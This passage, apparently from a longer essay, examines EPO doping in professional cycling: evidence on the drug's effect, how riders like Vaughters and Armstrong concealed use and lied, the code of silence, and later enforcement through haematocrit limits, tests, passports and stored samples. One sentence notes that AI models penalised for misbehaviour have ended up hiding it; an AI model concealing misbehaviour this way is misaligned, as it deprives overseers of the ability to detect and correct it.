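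The gains were harder to see in tests that were more like racing. When the riders produced as much power as they could for 45 minutes, the EPO group averaged 283 watts and the placebo group 277, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial ended with a 21.5 km race up Mont Ventoux. The EPO group averaged 1 hour, 40 minutes and 32 seconds, 17 seconds slower than the placebo group.

The race result is weaker evidence against EPO's effectiveness than it sounds. Only 44 men took part, and their times varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from EPO making riders 8 percent faster to making them nearly 10 percent slower. In the more informative 45-minute test, the EPO group produced 0.06 watts per kilogram of body weight more than the placebo group, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly less power to 0.16 watts per kilogram more, or about 4 percent. A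 gain of 10 to 15 percent therefore looks too high, at least for amateurs on this dose.

A much smaller gain would still matter to a professional. Before the trial, Heuberger and his colleagues calculated that an extra 0.17 watts per kilogram would take about two minutes off a professional's time up Mont Ventoux. By the same arithmetic, the extra 0.06 would save about 40 seconds, if that gain was real.

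These volunteers also differed from professionals. They trained on the bike for about five hours a week, against more than 20 for a professional, and raced for one day instead of three weeks. Some professionals also took much more EPO. Marty and colleagues quote a German inquiry according to which Bjarne Riis, who won the 1996 Tour, took 4,000 units every second day during the race, more than twice the trial's average dose, and had a haematocrit of at least 60 percent. Other experiments don't settle the matter. Alberdi-Garciandia and Santos-Concejero reviewed ten and found that EPO nearly always improved blood values and VO2max, but improved performance below maximum effort in only three of the seven that measured it.

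Riders' impressions are poor evidence of the size of the gain. Only nine of the 23 men who finished the trial on EPO thought they had received it, as did six of the 24 given salt water. Heuberger took this as a reason to doubt professionals who said they could feel the drug working.

Still, a rider decides whether to take the drug based on the gain he expects, even if he is wrong about it. With no test to fear, a rider with few scruples needs to expect only a small gain. According to road.cc, Jonathan Vaughters, an American who raced in Europe in the 1990s, later wrote that talent and hard work take an athlete 98 percent of the way and that doping might supply the rest. The 2 percent is a figure of speech, but it is about the size of the difference in the 45-minute test.

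Part of the argument against unenforceable rules holds even if EPO did little, as long as riders believed it worked. A rider who hid a useless injection deceived people just as much as one who hid a useful one. The claim that such rules drive out honest people depends more on the drug's real effect, because clean riders lose places only if it works. If the gain was small, some riders may have given up their careers because they overestimated their rivals' advantage.

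### The choice facing a new professional

Marty and colleagues describe a typical story from the period. A gifted amateur who doesn't dope competes closely with the best young riders from other countries. When he turns professional, the same rivals are much faster than he is. He soon realises that the difference is drugs, not better training, food or equipment. He can either dope too or drop out of professional cycling.

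Many of these riders came from poorer families, and cycling offered them recognition and good money when their other prospects were less appealing. The few who refused to dope and left seem to have had an alternative, such as a university degree or the chance of another career.

That fits the payoff model, but the worked example gave everyone the same outside option, so only conscience decided who left first. In cycling, a scrupulous rider with no other trade had a strong reason to stay and dope, while a less scrupulous rider with a degree might have left. Leaving is therefore a poor measure of a rider's honesty.

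Not every young rider faced a single, clear decision about doping. Some teams kept newcomers apart from the senior riders who were doping. Others introduced drugs gradually into a rider's training schedule once he had realised that he wasn't good enough without them. In the *Affidavit of Jonathan Vaughters*, which he swore for the US Anti-Doping Agency in 2012, Vaughters says he first got EPO from the doctor of a small Spanish team he joined in 1994. The doctor told him that it would only bring his haematocrit back to its natural level and prevent anaemia. This made the injection sound like medicine, which probably made it easier to accept. Excuses seem to have worked similarly in the die experiments.

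The people around an athlete could also push the other way. In the early 1980s Donati coached seven Italian middle-distance runners. Their federation wanted them to have blood transfusions, which, like EPO, increase the number of red cells and were not yet banned in sport. He told the runners he would resign if they accepted. All seven refused, and refused again when officials asked before the 1984 Olympics. By his account, the federation's other national coaches and their athletes accepted. He concluded that the coaches' honesty mattered more than the athletes'. This is Donati's own account of his courage, and the runners may have had other reasons to agree with him. But it suggests that lying cost is not simply a fixed trait of each athlete.

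Christian Vande Velde, a young teammate of Vaughters on the US Postal Service team in 1998, had not yet doped. According to Vaughters, Vande Velde accepted that he would probably have to one day, but hoped that a test for EPO would arrive first. If Vaughters understood him correctly, Vande Velde wanted the ban enforced.

### Jonathan Vaughters

Vaughters raced as a professional from 1994 to 2003 and has described the choice more fully than most riders. When he joined US Postal in 1998, he and the team doctor talked frankly about his earlier use of EPO, and the doctor gave him injections. The doctor also delivered the drug to riders in team water bottles packed with ice and labeled with each rider's name and dose. Vaughters writes that before that summer's police raids, riders who were already using drugs talked fairly openly about them with each other.

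Fans, sponsors and officials were in the position of the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, but riders often knew quite well what their teammates were doing. Newcomers knew less. A clean rider who kept losing could usually work out why, but he had no proof that would satisfy a tribunal.

Vaughters moved to the French team Crédit Agricole in 2000 and was surprised to find little doping there. He used up some leftover EPO in small amounts and began to wonder whether he wanted to keep taking drugs to stay in the sport. He says the stress of doping "took all of the youthful enthusiasm out of cycling" and made him want to retire earlier than he otherwise would have.

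Vaughters went on to manage a team and continued to hide his EPO use. In August 2005, when L'Équipe alleged that his former teammate Lance Armstrong had used EPO at the 1999 Tour, Vaughters discussed the US Postal team in *"No evidence of EPO" during Vaughters time at Postal* (Knapp, 2005). "I didn't see any evidence of EPO or anything like that," he said. Seven years later he swore that he had used EPO himself while riding for that team, and that Armstrong had injected himself in front of him.

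In 2006 Vaughters anonymously told The New York Times that he had used EPO, to support another former teammate who was confessing under his own name. He later explained that he had not wanted to risk his job in cycling. He confessed publicly in August 2012 in an essay for the same newspaper, writing, "I chose to lie over killing my dream" (quoted in Cyclingnews, *Vaughters admits to doping during career*).

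The affidavit is better evidence than the essay. He swore it under penalty of perjury, he stood to lose the benefits of cooperating if he lied, and much of what he admitted reflected badly on him. The essay gives his own view of why he did it, and Last Word on Nothing's *Another Cheater Confesses*, by a journalist who had interviewed him in 2003, called it self-serving. She objected that he presented himself as a victim of lax rules and timed his confession for when the case against Armstrong was about to expose him anyway. In the 2003 interview, he had argued that EPO use before the 1998 scandal was so widespread that "perhaps it shouldn't be considered cheating".

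That earlier excuse suggests that his sense of what counted as dishonest had shifted with what those around him did. By 2012 he was calling his decision a choice to lie. The two statements can't both be full accounts of how he felt in the 1990s, and he had reasons to say each when he did.

Even if his story is true, it doesn't support dropping the ban. He blames rules that anybody could get around. His remedy doesn't involve disclosure; he proposes stricter enforcement, so that young athletes never have the option of doping.

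### The Festina affair

A few days before the 1998 Tour de France, customs officers stopped a car belonging to the French team Festina at the Belgian border. They found 234 doses of EPO, 80 of human growth hormone and 160 of testosterone. The driver, Willy Voet, was one of the team's soigneurs, the assistants who massage riders and look after them at races. Police then arrested the team's manager and doctor, and the Tour expelled the team. After police raided other teams, some of those teams abandoned the race, and fewer than 100 of the 189 starters finished. By the end of 2000, all nine Festina riders in the race had admitted doping.

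Customs officers found the EPO in vials in the back of a car, so they didn't need to tell natural EPO from the manufactured kind. Drug tests played no part in the discovery. Donati had complained in 1994 that riders were using EPO while every test came back negative.

The sport's own methods could not enforce the ban, but other methods could have. EPO had to come from a pharmacy or a smuggler, and riders had to keep it cold. Delion remembered riders looking for ice cubes in hotels. Police might have exposed the system two years earlier. In January 1997 Cyclingnews relayed a claim that police had planned to search the teams as they returned to Italy from the start of the 1996 Giro d'Italia in Greece. An official of the Italian Olympic committee supposedly warned a dozen teams, and a convoy of cars carrying small refrigerators drove back through Albania, Montenegro and Croatia instead. The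 claim came from the head of a small team and his sporting director, and it should be treated with caution because the team head made it when a court had summoned him over financial irregularities.

The UCI had little interest in that kind of enforcement. Marty and colleagues found that the UCI saw doping as a threat to the sport's image and aimed to contain it, mainly by protecting riders' health. They don't think its leaders knowingly let dopers continue. Even so, calling the ban unenforceable leaves out that the sport's authorities did not try very hard to enforce it.

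The police raids made punishment more likely and potentially harsher, since a rider in France now faced a real chance of a search and might be jailed as well as suspended. Vaughters reacted as Becker's model predicts. He told his team director that he didn't want to ride the 1999 Tour if the team planned to bring drugs into France, and before one French race that June he left his EPO at home in Spain. But he kept using it, and at the start of that year's Tour his teammates' haematocrits were close to the limit. The raids seem to have changed where and how riders on his team used EPO more than whether they did.

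They may have had a larger effect on French teams. Delion said in 1997 that all of them were involved in doping, whereas Vaughters found little of it at Crédit Agricole three years later. These are two men's impressions, and Crédit Agricole may always have been cleaner than the rest. But the difference is in the direction we would expect if fear of the police had deterred doping where police were most active.

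### Who left and who changed

The evidence that riders left because of doping consists of individual stories. Aubier retired at 25 because he felt doping had debased the sport. Vaughters retired at 30 and reports that his teammate Kevin Livingston told him he had stopped early for the same reason. Marty and colleagues also mention the few riders who refused to dope and left for other careers.

At least two of these men had broken the rule before they left. Aubier said he had been forced to use banned substances, and Vaughters had used EPO for years. Most of those who left the lax group in the worked example had also broken the rule first. An unenforced ban can apparently turn people into cheats and then drive them out, so counting them only as honest people leaving, or only as people learning to lie, leaves out part of what happened to them.

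Nobody counted the riders who left clean. Many professionals lose their contracts because they aren't fast enough, and a clean rider who lost his for that reason would look like any other. He might not have known whether drugs had made the difference. Some promising amateurs probably heard what professional racing involved and never signed a contract. The commission heard mainly from people who had stayed in cycling, and they may say few riders left clean because they met few who did.

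This makes the estimates of drug use hard to interpret. Suppose 100 young riders turn professional. If 90 of them dope and nobody leaves, 90 percent of the field is doping. If 45 dope, five ride clean and 50 leave rather than dope, the figure is also 90 percent, although most of the original riders refused. Even an accurate survey of the riders who remain can't distinguish the two cases.

Some riders neither doped nor left. Voet said that three riders on the Festina team were clean, although the team organised doping for the others. Nobody knows how many such riders there were, but they show that the choice between doping and leaving was not quite as stark as Marty and colleagues describe it.

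The evidence that riders turned to doping is stronger, because many of them later confessed, but it is less clear how many were honest beforehand. Cyclists had used drugs for about a century. Marty and colleagues report that five of 25 urine samples from a 1955 race contained stimulants. In 1965, tests found amphetamines in 37 percent of Belgian professionals and 23 percent of amateurs, and reports from Italy had 46 percent of professionals testing positive. *Investigations beginning to reveal full extent of abuse*, in The Irish Times, reported that the Italian rider Gianluigi Barsotelli had been seeing one of Conconi's staff since 1986 and began taking EPO in 1993, the last year of his career. If he was already doping by then, he did not start because of EPO.

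The difference between the earlier and later figures, though, does not measure the effect of an unenforceable ban. Some of the earlier riders broke no rule, since the UCI had no list of banned drugs until 1967. The 1965 figures also come from urine tests, which detect only recent use, whereas the 1994 figure comes from insiders' estimates. Cycling had never been very honest about drugs, which weakens the claim that the EPO ban corrupted an honest sport but has less bearing on the claim that EPO made matters worse. Riders told the commission that doping had become more frequent and better organised by the end of the 1980s, but they came to see it as necessary just to keep up only once EPO arrived.

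Clean riders fell behind because their rivals took EPO, and they would also have fallen behind if the UCI had permitted it. Permission would have spared users the need to hide their use and lie about it, but a rider who feared for his health would still have had to take the drug or lose. The fear was reasonable, since EPO thickens the blood. Former riders told the commission that they got up at night to pedal a stationary bicycle and keep their blood moving. Newspapers linked the drug to the deaths of 18 European cyclists in the late 1980s, though nobody proved the connection. The departures are therefore much stronger evidence against the lack of enforcement than against the ban.

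Cycling offers a rough comparison on that last point. Several American cyclists had blood transfusions before the 1984 Olympics, when no rule seems to have forbidden them. They admitted it afterwards, kept their medals and were not punished, although the national federation disciplined some of its officials and banned the practice in January 1985. Riders risked little by admitting to something that had been allowed, but that didn't guarantee candour. Francesco Moser, an Italian who twice broke the record for the distance ridden in an hour in 1984, reportedly acknowledged in 1999 that he had used transfusions, which were legal at the time, but in 2014 he was quoted as saying that he hadn't used any.

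## How breaking a rule turns into lying about it

The American cyclists who had blood transfusions before the 1984 Olympics could admit it afterwards at little risk, because no rule had forbidden it. Once a rule carries a penalty, anyone who still breaks it has a reason to hide what they did.

### When hiding pays

Suppose a sport's organisers detect 90 percent of the riders who use a banned drug openly but only 1 percent of those who hide it, and the penalty is 100. The expected penalty is then 90 for open use and 1 for hidden use, so hiding reduces it by 89. The concealment cost, k, is only 2 in the worked example. In general, hiding is worthwhile when the fall in the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds k. With these detection rates, the penalty must exceed about 2.25 (2 ÷ 0.89) before even a rider with no conscience would hide.

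Someone who dislikes deceiving people needs a saving large enough to cover both k and their lying cost, L. The table applies this to the scrupulous group from the worked example, 100 people whose lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 40 and who each gain 20 by breaking the rule.

| Penalty (F) | Break the rule openly (%) | Break it and hide (%) | Comply (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
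| 10 | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 44 | 56 |
| 100 | 0 | 42.5 | 57.5 |

When the penalty is 10, most people break the rule openly and accept the penalty, much as they would a parking charge. Once the penalty passes about 22, nobody benefits from breaking the rule openly. More than half the group then obey it, and the rest deceive people about breaking it. Raising the penalty from 25 to 100 makes hardly anyone else obey, because people who hide their rule-breaking rarely expect to be penalized.

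AI developers have seen the same pattern, where a model penalised for misbehaviour ends up hiding it. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that this is a general risk, and Google reported an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026).

After the French police raids of 1998 made open drug use in cycling more dangerous, riders took more trouble to hide it. One former rider told Marty and colleagues that people used to carry drugs around and hand them to riders after races, but stopped after the Festina affair. Marty and colleagues also report that riders began to use code names for the drugs. The fullest account of the precautions is in USADA's case against Lance Armstrong, *Reasoned Decision of the United States Anti-Doping Agency on Disqualification and Ineligibility* (2012). At the 1999 Tour, a motorcyclist delivered EPO to Armstrong's US Postal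 team. The staff brought it to the riders in loaded syringes, and the doctor took the empty ones away in a bag or a Coke can. Before a public weigh-in, a team employee found makeup to cover a bruise that a syringe had left on Armstrong's arm. At a race in Spain in 2000, Armstrong had just taken testosterone when his teammate George Hincapie learned that drug testers were at the hotel and texted him, and Armstrong dropped out of the race.

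### Denial in public, openness in private

Someone who breaks a rule and hides it may not have to lie until somebody asks about it. In cycling, both riders and officials gave misleading answers when asked about doping. Hein Verbruggen acknowledged the doping problem in his manifesto when he ran for president of the UCI in 1991. After he won, according to Marty and colleagues, the UCI's leaders publicly presented doping as surprising misconduct by a few individuals, although they knew it was endemic.

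Riders had less reason to pretend among themselves. A former team manager told the commission that they were open with each other about doping and kept silent only towards outsiders. People in cycling called this silence *omertà*, after the Mafia's code of silence.

The code of silence depended on everyone who knew keeping quiet. Suppose ten people know about a team's doping, and each has a 5 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With a penalty of 100, breaking the rule is no longer worthwhile for anybody in the worked example, however well they hide it. If pressure from the others cuts each person's chance of talking to 0.5 percent, the chance that somebody talks falls to about 5 percent, and doping is worthwhile again for anyone with a lying cost below 13. So a rider who hid his doping had a strong interest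 in his teammates' silence, as did his doctor and manager.

### What happened to those who spoke

The organisers of the 1999 Tour called it the Tour of Renewal, hoping to put the Festina scandal behind them. Christophe Bassons, a French rider, wrote a daily column about the race for Le Parisien and often mentioned doping. Armstrong, who had not been known as a climber, won the mountain stage to Sestrières easily, and Bassons wrote that the performance had "shocked" the other riders. During the next day's stage, Armstrong rode up to him, called him a disgrace and told him to get out of cycling. Two of Armstrong's teammates described the incident in affidavits for USADA. Marty and colleagues write that speaking out effectively ended Bassons's career.

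In the payoff model, honest people leave because they lose to cheats and have something better to do. Bassons's case suggests another way an unenforced ban can drive them out. Dopers who depend on silence have a reason to get rid of anyone who won't keep quiet, even someone who is no threat to them in the race.

Another rider who refused to dope with his team found that it had orders to ride against him at the next event. The Italian rider Filippo Simeoni, who had testified against the doctor Michele Ferrari, said that Armstrong told him at the 2004 Tour, "I can destroy you," and mimed zipping his lips. Video footage supports his account.

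Riders also had good reason not to confess to their own doping. One told the commission that those who confessed had trouble finding another team, whereas a doper who accepted his suspension often found his way back. The formal rules also discouraged confession because an admission counted as a violation, just as a positive test did, as the cycling blog inrng explained in 2012. A rider who kept quiet avoided both the sport's penalty and his colleagues' anger. Riders still kept quiet after the EPO years. In 2014, no rider approached the commission to confess to something new, and the only ones who volunteered information were already under sanction and wanted a shorter ban.

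The ban explains only part of this. Sponsors and broadcasters also punished cycling for doping, and they might have done so even if the UCI had permitted EPO. German public television stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour after a German rider tested positive. Francesco Moser apparently retracted his admission about transfusions, even though they had been legal. Lifting a ban removes the official reason to lie, but people may still lie about something that fans or employers despise.

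### How "clean" came to mean "never tested positive"

Some riders found ways to deny doping without, as they saw it, telling a lie. Marty and colleagues found no agreed definition of "clean" within the sport. Some riders who took banned substances considered themselves clean because nobody had caught them, because no test could yet detect what they were taking, or because they stopped before a big race. Dopers sometimes said "I have never tested positive" to suggest that they had never doped. In the payoff model, such definitions reduce the lying cost, because a rider who would find it hard to say "I have never used EPO" may not mind saying that he is clean.

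A negative test means little if the test rarely detects the drug. Suppose 80 of 100 riders dope, and a test detects 1 percent of dopers and never flags a clean rider. About 79 dopers pass along with the 20 clean riders, so about 80 percent of those who pass are dopers, almost the same share as before the test.

Armstrong's supporters could point to the tests he had passed, about 200 by Marty and colleagues' count, but these were weak evidence that he was clean because the results weren't independent. If each test had an independent 1 percent chance of catching a doper, he would pass all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. But a test that can't detect a drug won't detect it on the 200th attempt either, and a rider who avoids the testers whenever he has drugs in his body can also keep passing.

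Armstrong told an interviewer after the 1999 Tour, "Certainly I have never tested positive," but he had tested positive for cortisone in the first days of that race. Emma O'Reilly testified that while she was giving him a massage, he and team officials agreed to have the doctor backdate a prescription for a skin cream. She recalled him saying, "Now, Emma, you know enough to bring me down." The UCI accepted the prescription.

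Armstrong was still pointing to his drug tests in October 2012, when USADA published its evidence. One of the agency's witnesses told Goldman (2012), in *Doping Agency Outlines Evidence Against Armstrong*, that the riders who had confessed had never failed a test either. In fact, Tyler Hamilton had failed one in 2004 and Floyd Landis in 2006, but both had already left Armstrong's team. They later testified that they had doped while riding with him and passed their tests.

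The commission came across one more sign that riders were reluctant to help the testers. By its 2015 report, drug test forms had a box riders could tick to let scientists use their samples, anonymously, for research into new detection methods. The commission heard that riders left it unticked more than 95 percent of the time. That figure is hearsay, and it is a share of forms rather than riders. Refusing looks suspicious because clean riders stand to gain from better tests, but a rider may also leave the box blank because he is tired or doubts that the research will be anonymous.

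### Armstrong's denials

Armstrong won the Tour seven times, from 1999 to 2005, and the more he won, the more he stood to lose by confessing. In 2004 he and Tailwind Sports, the company behind his team, began a legal fight over an unpaid $5 million with SCA Promotions, which had insured his bonuses, according to Courthouse News. The arbitrators had to decide whether he had doped. In a deposition in November 2005 and at a hearing the following January, he swore that he had never taken a performance-enhancing drug in connection with his career. He also swore that Ferrari had never suggested a doping programme to him and that Hamilton had not doped while on his team. Hamilton later testified that he had watched Armstrong use EPO at the 1999 Tour, and that they had both received blood transfusions in adjoining hotel rooms during the 2000 Tour.

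Armstrong's denials drew in other people. Vaughters had exchanged text messages with Frankie Andreu, another former teammate, about doping at US Postal, and the messages became evidence in the SCA case. Armstrong's lawyers then asked Vaughters for an affidavit, in which he swore that he had no personal knowledge that any team in the Tour, including Armstrong's 2005 team, had engaged in prohibited conduct. USADA calls the affidavit "artfully worded". Vaughters had left Armstrong's team before the 2000 season, so the statement may have been accurate about 2005, but it gave a false impression of the years he knew about.

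The denials began to fail in April 2010, when Landis told USADA about doping at US Postal. Federal prosecutors were also investigating the team. That summer, Armstrong asked former teammates and others to sign affidavits that there had been no "systematic" doping, and he asked Hincapie to stay in Europe to avoid or delay testifying. The prosecutors dropped their case in February 2012, and USADA interviewed most of its witnesses over the next four months.

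More than two dozen people gave USADA sworn statements, including 15 professional cyclists, 11 of whom had been Armstrong's teammates. Five of the eight men who rode the 1999 Tour with him described his doping and admitted their own. USADA did not need a positive test, because the rules allowed it to prove doping by any reliable means.

USADA attributes the change to the riders' courage, and some of them needed it. Hamilton testified that Armstrong accosted him in a restaurant in 2011 and threatened to make his life hell. But the riders' incentives had changed too. A rider who lied to a grand jury risked prosecution for perjury, and each one who told the truth made it more dangerous for the next to lie. USADA could also offer shorter bans to those who cooperated. In the example of the ten insiders, the code survived as long as each person expected the others to keep it, and once several had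 talked, the rest had little left to protect by keeping silent.

Armstrong sued to stop USADA. A judge dismissed his first complaint within hours and his second in August 2012, and three days later Armstrong gave up his right to a hearing. USADA banned him for life and disqualified all his results since August 1998. Because there was no hearing, nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the published account comes from the prosecuting side. In January 2013 Armstrong admitted on television that he had doped in all seven victories, which removed most of the doubt.

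Armstrong's lies may have made his punishment worse. Anti-doping rules normally set a time limit of eight years, which would have protected his first five Tour wins. USADA argued that the limit did not apply because he had concealed his doping, including by lying under oath. Inrng noted that this argument was disputed, and no arbitrator ruled on it in his case because he didn't contest the case. Bjarne Riis, by contrast, confessed in 2007 to doping that was more than eight years old and received no ban.

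Even without that argument, each denial raised his disclosure cost, D. If he had confessed in 1999, he would have lost one race and been suspended. By 2006, confessing would also have exposed him to a perjury charge and put at risk the money he had gained by denying that he doped. Goldman reported in 2012 that he might have to repay millions from two cases that had initially gone his way. Few other riders had so much to protect or so much power over their colleagues, so his case is a poor guide to how an ordinary doper behaves. But anyone who has lied once can face the same problem, because the longer they keep lying, the more they lose by confessing.

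### Whether lying about one rule weakens others

Critics of unenforceable rules often fear that people who get used to breaking one rule will lose respect for the rest. People said this about Prohibition, and the American judicial officer quoted in The Spectator thought so in 1921.

In *Self-Defeating Crimes* (2000), quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, the legal scholar William Stuntz argued that ordinary people have neither the time nor the training to learn what is in criminal codes. They avoid serious wrongs mainly because others think them seriously wrong, and only secondarily because they might go to jail. If he is right, an unenforced rule does little harm by itself, because few people were taking their morals from the statute book. The blog's author adds that he and most other American drivers knowingly exceed speed limits, and he doubts that this makes them villains.

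Speeding is an imperfect comparison, though, because drivers do it openly. They don't have to sign a statement that they kept to the limit or persuade their passengers to keep quiet. Stuntz's point also doesn't rule out harm of another kind. If people take their standards from those around them, as Gächter and Schulz suggest, a sport or a class where everyone lies about one thing may make other lies seem more normal.

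Nadler (2005), in *Flouting the Law*, tested more directly whether one unjust law makes people less willing to obey unrelated ones. She had found no earlier experiment on this question. The closest study was a 1988 telephone survey of American taxpayers. People who said that a friend, neighbour or coworker had been made to pay too much tax thought the tax laws were less fair and were more inclined to cheat. But people who already meant to cheat may simply have been more willing to believe such stories.

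In Nadler's first experiment, 98 undergraduates read six newspaper stories, supposedly for a study of emotions and journalism. Three described real or proposed laws, such as one that would let landlords search tenants' apartments without a warrant. Half the students read versions that made the laws seem reasonable, and half read versions that made them seem unjust. A different experimenter then asked them, in what looked like a separate study, how likely they were to break various everyday laws. In the 2002 version of the paper, she reported that those who had read about unjust laws were more willing to commit unrelated offences such as traffic violations, petty theft and breach of copyright.

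The experiment measured what students said they would do minutes after reading the stories, not what they did. The "just" laws were only moderately popular, scoring 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 9 in a pilot test with other students, while the unjust ones scored 2.95. A larger problem is that Nadler studied laws people thought unfair, whereas people often think an unenforceable rule is fair. Christian Vande Velde hoped for a test that would make the ban on EPO work. Someone like him may lose respect for the authorities, or for his rivals, without concluding that rules don't matter. Nobody in the experiment had to lie about breaking a rule either, so it can't show what years of lying do to a person.

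Cycling offers better evidence that rule-breaking spreads in a more practical way, when people break further rules to hide the first breach. Armstrong's team backdated a prescription to explain a positive test, and he lied under oath to keep his bonuses. A doctor for the Dutch team Rabobank wrote false medical certificates. None of this requires a general contempt for law, because each new offence made sense to someone who already had something to hide. Some of these offences, such as perjury, were more serious in law than the doping.

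Marty and colleagues also heard that technical cheating, in which riders gain small advantages from illegal equipment, had increased as better testing reduced what they could gain from drugs. Years of doping could have made riders more willing to cheat in other ways, but the same riders could equally have been looking for another advantage nobody could detect.

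## Proxy limits, better tests and stored samples

From 1997 onwards, officials found ways to enforce part of the previously unenforceable ban on EPO, and riders adjusted to each one.

### The 50 percent limit

In 1996 team doctors and managers asked the UCI to start checking riders' blood, because they feared somebody would die in one of the big stage races. Some riders had haematocrits of 58 to 60 percent. The UCI responded in 1997 with a limit of 50 percent (47 percent for women). Marty and colleagues heard that the UCI had wanted 53 percent and that the riders asked for 50.

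The rule was a proxy limit, a cap on something measurable, here red cells, that stands in for conduct nobody can measure. Haematocrit is a poor guide to EPO use. An anti-doping expert told the commission that over 90 percent of riders had a natural haematocrit of around 42 to 43 percent. A rider at 43 could use EPO to raise his level by about a sixth, to 50, without breaking the limit, while a rider at 49 had almost nothing to gain. The philosophers Savulescu and Foddy write in *Le Tour and Failure of Zero Tolerance* that 2.5 percent of men exceed 50 percent without any drug. They mention Charles Wegelius, a British rider whom officials banned in 2003 and then cleared. Doctors had removed his spleen after an accident, which raised his red-cell count.

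One former rider told the commission that riders took the limit as permission to use EPO up to 50 percent, and that anyone who hadn't used it before 1997 had certainly started afterwards. Another, whose natural level was 43 to 45 percent, checked his blood in a centrifuge after each use to make sure he stayed below 50. The first rider's claim that everyone had started is too strong, since Willy Voet said that three Festina riders were still clean in 1998. EPO use also had limited room to grow if most Italian professionals were already using it by 1994. But Marty and colleagues concluded that the limit spread the drug further because it condoned moderate use.

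The payoff model shows how a cap could do that. In the scrupulous group, 42.5 percent break the rule when the gain from doing so is 20, but only 22.5 percent do if a cap reduces the gain to 12. If people also start to think of use below the cap as more or less allowed, and everyone's lying cost falls by 10 as a result, the share rises to 47.5 percent. Honest people may still be better off. If the harm they suffer from cheating rivals shrinks in proportion to the gain, their payoff is about 41 instead of 37, because each cheating rival has a smaller advantage, even though more rivals cheat.

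Some riders' sense of wrongdoing does seem to have faded. Jan Ullrich, a former Tour winner implicated in doping, reportedly said on retiring that he had a clear conscience and had never defrauded anyone. But riders had plenty of other reasons to feel that way, including that many of their rivals were doping.

The limit probably worked as a health rule, and Marty and colleagues think it prevented deaths. It was less effective as a check on doping, because riders learned to bring a reading down within half an hour, and the testers usually came in the morning, when riders expected them. Staff taking blood sometimes noticed fresh needle marks.

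The UCI tried a different proxy in 2011, when it banned injections that had no medical purpose. Møller (2011), in *UCI's No Needle Policy*, predicted that dopers would hide their needles as carefully as they already hid their EPO, while riders who injected vitamins to recover would obey and give up a harmless practice. He had no data, and he may have underestimated how much the rule would help investigators, who no longer had to prove what had been in a syringe. But he identified a problem with proxy limits in general, which is that they can also restrict people who never did what the limits are meant to prevent.

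### How riders responded to the EPO test

In April 2001 the UCI adopted a urine test for manufactured EPO that a French laboratory had developed. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments had set up after the Festina affair, had not yet validated it.

Riders switched to smaller, more frequent doses of EPO, which were harder to detect. They also went back to storing their own blood and returning it to their bodies before or during a race, which no test could detect. Armstrong's team made this change at the 2000 Tour after hearing a rumour that a test for EPO was coming. Riders had largely given up transfusions when EPO arrived because somebody has to store and transport the blood, and mistakes can be fatal. The Spanish rider Jesús Manzano said that a badly kept bag left him shivering and that a larger amount would have killed him. For riders who switched, the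 test mainly made doping more dangerous and more work to conceal, and did much less to raise their chance of being caught.

The chance of detection also depended on how often the UCI used the test. Laboratories looked for EPO only if somebody ordered and paid for the analysis. One laboratory told the commission that it had handled 278 samples for the UCI between January and November 2014 and checked 29 of them for EPO. If a laboratory runs a test on a tenth of samples, and the test catches half of the users it is run on, the chance of catching a user is 5 percent per sample.

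The UCI also told teams about new detection methods and how long after use they worked. At the 2008 Tour, the French anti-doping agency ran the testing instead, and it introduced a test for a new, longer-acting form of EPO without telling the riders. Several tested positive, including the Italian Riccardo Riccò. Their doctors had presumably assured them that the drug was safe from detection. A test catches the most riders when they don't know it exists, so announcing it in advance makes it much less useful, though the announcement may persuade some riders to stop doping.

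### Comparing riders with their own past

In 2008 the UCI became the first international federation to introduce the athlete biological passport, a record of each rider's blood values over time. The 50 percent limit was the same for everyone, whereas the passport is used to judge whether a reading is plausible for a particular rider. Suppose one rider's haematocrit has always been between 41 and 45 percent, and another's between 47 and 50. A reading of 49 would be within the old limit for both, but under the passport it would raise suspicion only about the first rider.

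Besides haematocrit, the passport records the share of red cells that are newly made. EPO makes the body produce more young cells, while a transfusion adds older ones and leads the body to produce fewer. The passport can therefore pick up the effects of doping after the drug has gone, even for a new version of EPO that no laboratory has a test for. It can't always identify the cause, and an odd reading may be innocent, because training at altitude also increases the number of red cells.

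An abnormal record can lead to a ban by itself, but it has been at least as useful for deciding whom to test. In the passport's first three years, 26 riders tested positive for EPO or similar drugs, and in 20 of those cases a suspicious blood profile had led to the test. Only three riders had been convicted of blood doping before the passport was introduced.

Riders responded by doping less heavily. One told the commission that his doctor had limited him to transfusions less than half the size of the ones Armstrong's team had used. Insiders estimated that the gain from doping, once 10 to 15 percent, had fallen to about 3 to 5 percent. The earlier figure was probably too high, and the later one may be too, but a fall of about two-thirds would still matter.

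In the worked example, a fall of that size would reduce the gain from 20 to about 7 and the harm to honest competitors from 30 to 10. An honest rider would then get at least 40 even if every rival doped, more than the 30 available outside the sport. No honest rider would need to leave, and those who had left could come back one at a time instead of all together. A rule that catches few people can therefore still protect honest competitors if it forces cheats to dope on a small scale.

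The commission's evidence fits this account but isn't strong. Marty and colleagues report that clean riders gained a chance to win, particularly on shorter stages. But when they asked in 2014 how many professionals were still doping, one respected figure in the sport said 90 percent and another said about 20. Many said they didn't know.

### Undetectable for now

A rider who uses a drug that no test can find today may still be caught later, if somebody keeps his sample. In 2005 the French laboratory that had developed the EPO test ran improved versions of it on leftover urine from the 1998 and 1999 Tours. Of the 84 samples from 1999, 20 contained manufactured EPO, 34 did not, and 30 had deteriorated too much to give a result. The laboratory did this as research and did not know whose samples they were. L'Équipe obtained the matching forms and reported that six of the positive samples were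 Armstrong's.

Better tests do not get a rule enforced if the people in charge would rather not know who broke it. Armstrong kept his titles for another seven years. The UCI commissioned an inquiry into the affair, but Marty and colleagues found that the UCI had deliberately limited it to procedural questions and, together with Armstrong's team, had helped draft the report.

Retesting has had much more effect at the Olympics. Anti-doping bodies may now keep samples for up to ten years and test them again. *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (Wassong, 2026), a history of the IOC's anti-doping policy, lists 54 positives from 1,053 retests for Beijing 2008 and 73 from 2,727 for London 2012. In 2013, the official totals were 14 positives for Beijing and 11 for London.

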